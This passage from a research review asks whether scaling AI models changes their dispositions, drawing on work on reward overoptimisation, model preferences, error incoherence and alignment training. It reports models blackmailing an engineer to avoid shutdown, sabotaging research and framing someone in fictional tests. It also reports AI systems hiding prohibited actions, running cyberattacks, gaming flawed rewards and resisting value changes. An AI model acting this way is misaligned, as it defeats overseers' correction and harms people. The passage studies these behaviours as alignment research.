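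Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a less dramatic limit for rewards learned from comparisons. In their mathematical model, the most that optimisation can add to true reward is roughly:

Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)})

Here Δ is the gain, σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given question. If K is smaller than log(pM), stronger optimisation can still help. Once K exceeds log(pM), the data no longer support a larger gain, and the system risks optimising the reward model's mistakes.

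More data raises the limit very slowly. If pM is 1,000, the maximum gain is about 3.7σ, and a thousand times as much data raises it by only 41%, to about 5.3σ. The predicted effect of the amount of data fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well. But Aouad and colleagues used only one language model, with 4 billion parameters, so they did not test whether a larger one would exploit the reward more.

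The prediction about flawed rewards therefore holds in some settings, and theory gives a reason to take it seriously for very capable agents. The best controlled comparisons of language models do not show that size alone makes exploitation worse, but they only cover models up to 32 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026.

### Do larger models have different preferences?

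Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked questions with the options in both orders, because a model may tend to choose whichever comes first.

They then looked for a set of scores that would explain each model's choices. Each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which represents how much its value fluctuates from one choice to another. The probability that a model prefers x to y is:

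P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The function Φ turns the result into a probability. If x's average is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If no set of scores predicts the choices well, the model's preferences do not form a consistent ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models ranked options more consistently. They measured how often a model preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle 25% of the time, while the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models chose the option that scored highest in their own rankings more than 60% of the time.

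The content of the preferences changed too. More capable models agreed with each other more, more strongly disliked gaining power through force, and were more opposed to future changes in their own values. Their attitude to gaining power without coercion showed no trend with scale. If these answers reflect dispositions, scaling a model changes its dispositions.

However, the growing consistency could partly reflect better understanding. A small model that does not understand two outcomes will choose between them almost at random, and a larger model may show a preference simply because it understands the question. The 23 models also differed in training data and methods as well as size, because they came from several developers. A better test would give models of several sizes the same training and use only questions that the smallest one clearly understands.

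It is also uncertain how well forced choices predict behaviour. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made choices implying that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly. They also say that if a model opposes changes to its values in this test, that does not mean it actively resists them.

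To show that knowledge changes more than dispositions, researchers would need to measure both on a comparable scale. An exam score can rise from 30% to 90%, but there is no obvious way to tell whether that is a bigger change than a stronger dislike of coercion.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They divided error into two parts:

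error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers change between attempts. A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors show no consistent direction scores 1.

A model can become more accurate while its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, rises. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its total error is 0.40, and its error-incoherence is 25%. If a larger model has a squared bias and a variance of 0.05 each, its total error is only 0.10 but its error-incoherence is 50%, even though its answers vary less than the small model's.

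The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exams, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as inconsistent as those of the smaller models, or more so, but the trend was noisy.

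In a toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. They take this to mean that a network learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps. This hints that scale can improve aims as well as ability, unlike the pattern from evolution, but the networks only had to copy a single correct objective.

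The paper drew a lot of criticism. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that this technical measure is not what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. By this measure, a broken program that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. In the comments, a member of the research team agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

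Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another member of the team, defended the main findings and pointed out that larger or more intelligent systems were less consistent in two of three settings. But those two were the toy experiment and a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. The third setting, which compared real language models by size, gave the mixed result.

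The effect of longer reasoning has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, on some questions, a long argument may make more answers plausible than a short one can. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied mistakes because of the questions, regardless of the model.

The larger problem is that most of these tests measure skill, not dispositions. A model that repeatedly chooses the same wrong answer on a chemistry exam has probably learned something false, and its bias isn't evidence about its goals. Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks had no important flaws in the objective. They worry that if a training objective were wrong, the resulting bias would account for most of a capable model's errors, because scaling would remove the other kinds. That would fit the prediction about flawed rewards.

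### How far alignment training carries over

Developers can also change a model's dispositions without making it larger. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime.

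The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with a larger set of about 85 million tokens (words or parts of words).

Training on quite different conversations produced the same improvement with far less data, only 3 million tokens. In these conversations, a person faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, whereas the tests put Claude itself in the dilemma and asked it to act. The model trained this way also did best overall on a separate audit of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the audit results to a similar degree.

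In another experiment, the team trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. When the team gave smaller models similar training on the constitution, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is less encouraging. It reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions.

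The two reports conflict less than they first appear to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training solved the problem on a particular test without improving behaviour elsewhere. They showed that training can carry over to an unfamiliar situation, while Lindsey describes how often it fails to. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar dilemmas, but it still misbehaved much more than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those dilemmas.

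Neither report shows whether dispositions become more stable as models grow. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and say they have no systematic evidence on scale. They also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards if its training encourages that. But dispositions can change quickly when someone selects for them, as with the foxes. Training on a few million tokens changed the model's behaviour a great deal without making the model larger.

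### A language model has no hypothalamus

The comparison with the brain is weakest where it treats knowledge and motivation as separate. An ordinary language model has no separate part that supplies drives, and people normally use it without the reward model that helped train it. Any dispositions the language model acquired are stored in the same weights (the network's adjustable numbers) as its knowledge of history and grammar.

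Training that adds knowledge can therefore change a model's dispositions too, whereas reading about hunger does not change the cells that cause hunger in a person. The stories that Kutasov and colleagues used were just more text for the model to learn from, but they changed its behavior. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models develop similar preferences because they learn from much of the same text.

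The separation need not be absolute. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method that confines potentially dangerous knowledge, though not drives, to modules that developers can switch on or off.

Scaling also differs between brains and AI systems. In the simplest version of the evolutionary story, the cortex grew while the old drives stayed in place. When developers build a larger model, they usually train a new network and often change its data and rewards as well. If the larger model has different preferences, any of these changes might be the cause.

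### A closer match and how to test it

The agents that Pan and colleagues trained are closer to the brain than an ordinary language model because they have a fixed outside reward. An even closer design would keep the reward active after the initial training and let the agent keep learning from it. It would have several rewards that could conflict, such as those for food, safety and exploration, and their strength would depend on the agent's condition. The agent would also learn to predict these rewards, much as Byrnes thinks the brain does, so that new ideas could become attractive or frightening.

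Researchers could train such agents at many sizes in a simulated world, with identical rewards and the same amount of experience. They could then move them to a new world that offered a cheap substitute for each reward, comparable to refined sugar. For each agent, they would measure four things:

- how much it had learned about the world
- how much effort or danger it would accept for each original reward
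- how often it chose the substitutes
- how well it achieved what the designers had wanted

If the analogy is right, larger agents would know much more but make similar trade-offs between food, safety and exploration when given the same options. They would also find and use the substitutes more often. If their trade-offs changed greatly with size, a fixed reward would not be enough to keep motivation stable. If larger agents ignored the substitutes and did what the designers wanted, the prediction about flawed rewards would fail in the setting most favourable to it.

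Two further comparisons would help explain the result. In the first, researchers would switch off the rewards in half the agents before the move to see whether stable aims depend on continued reinforcement. In the second, they would slightly change the strength of one reward, which acts as a drive, while keeping the network the same size, and compare the effect with that of making the network a hundred times as large.
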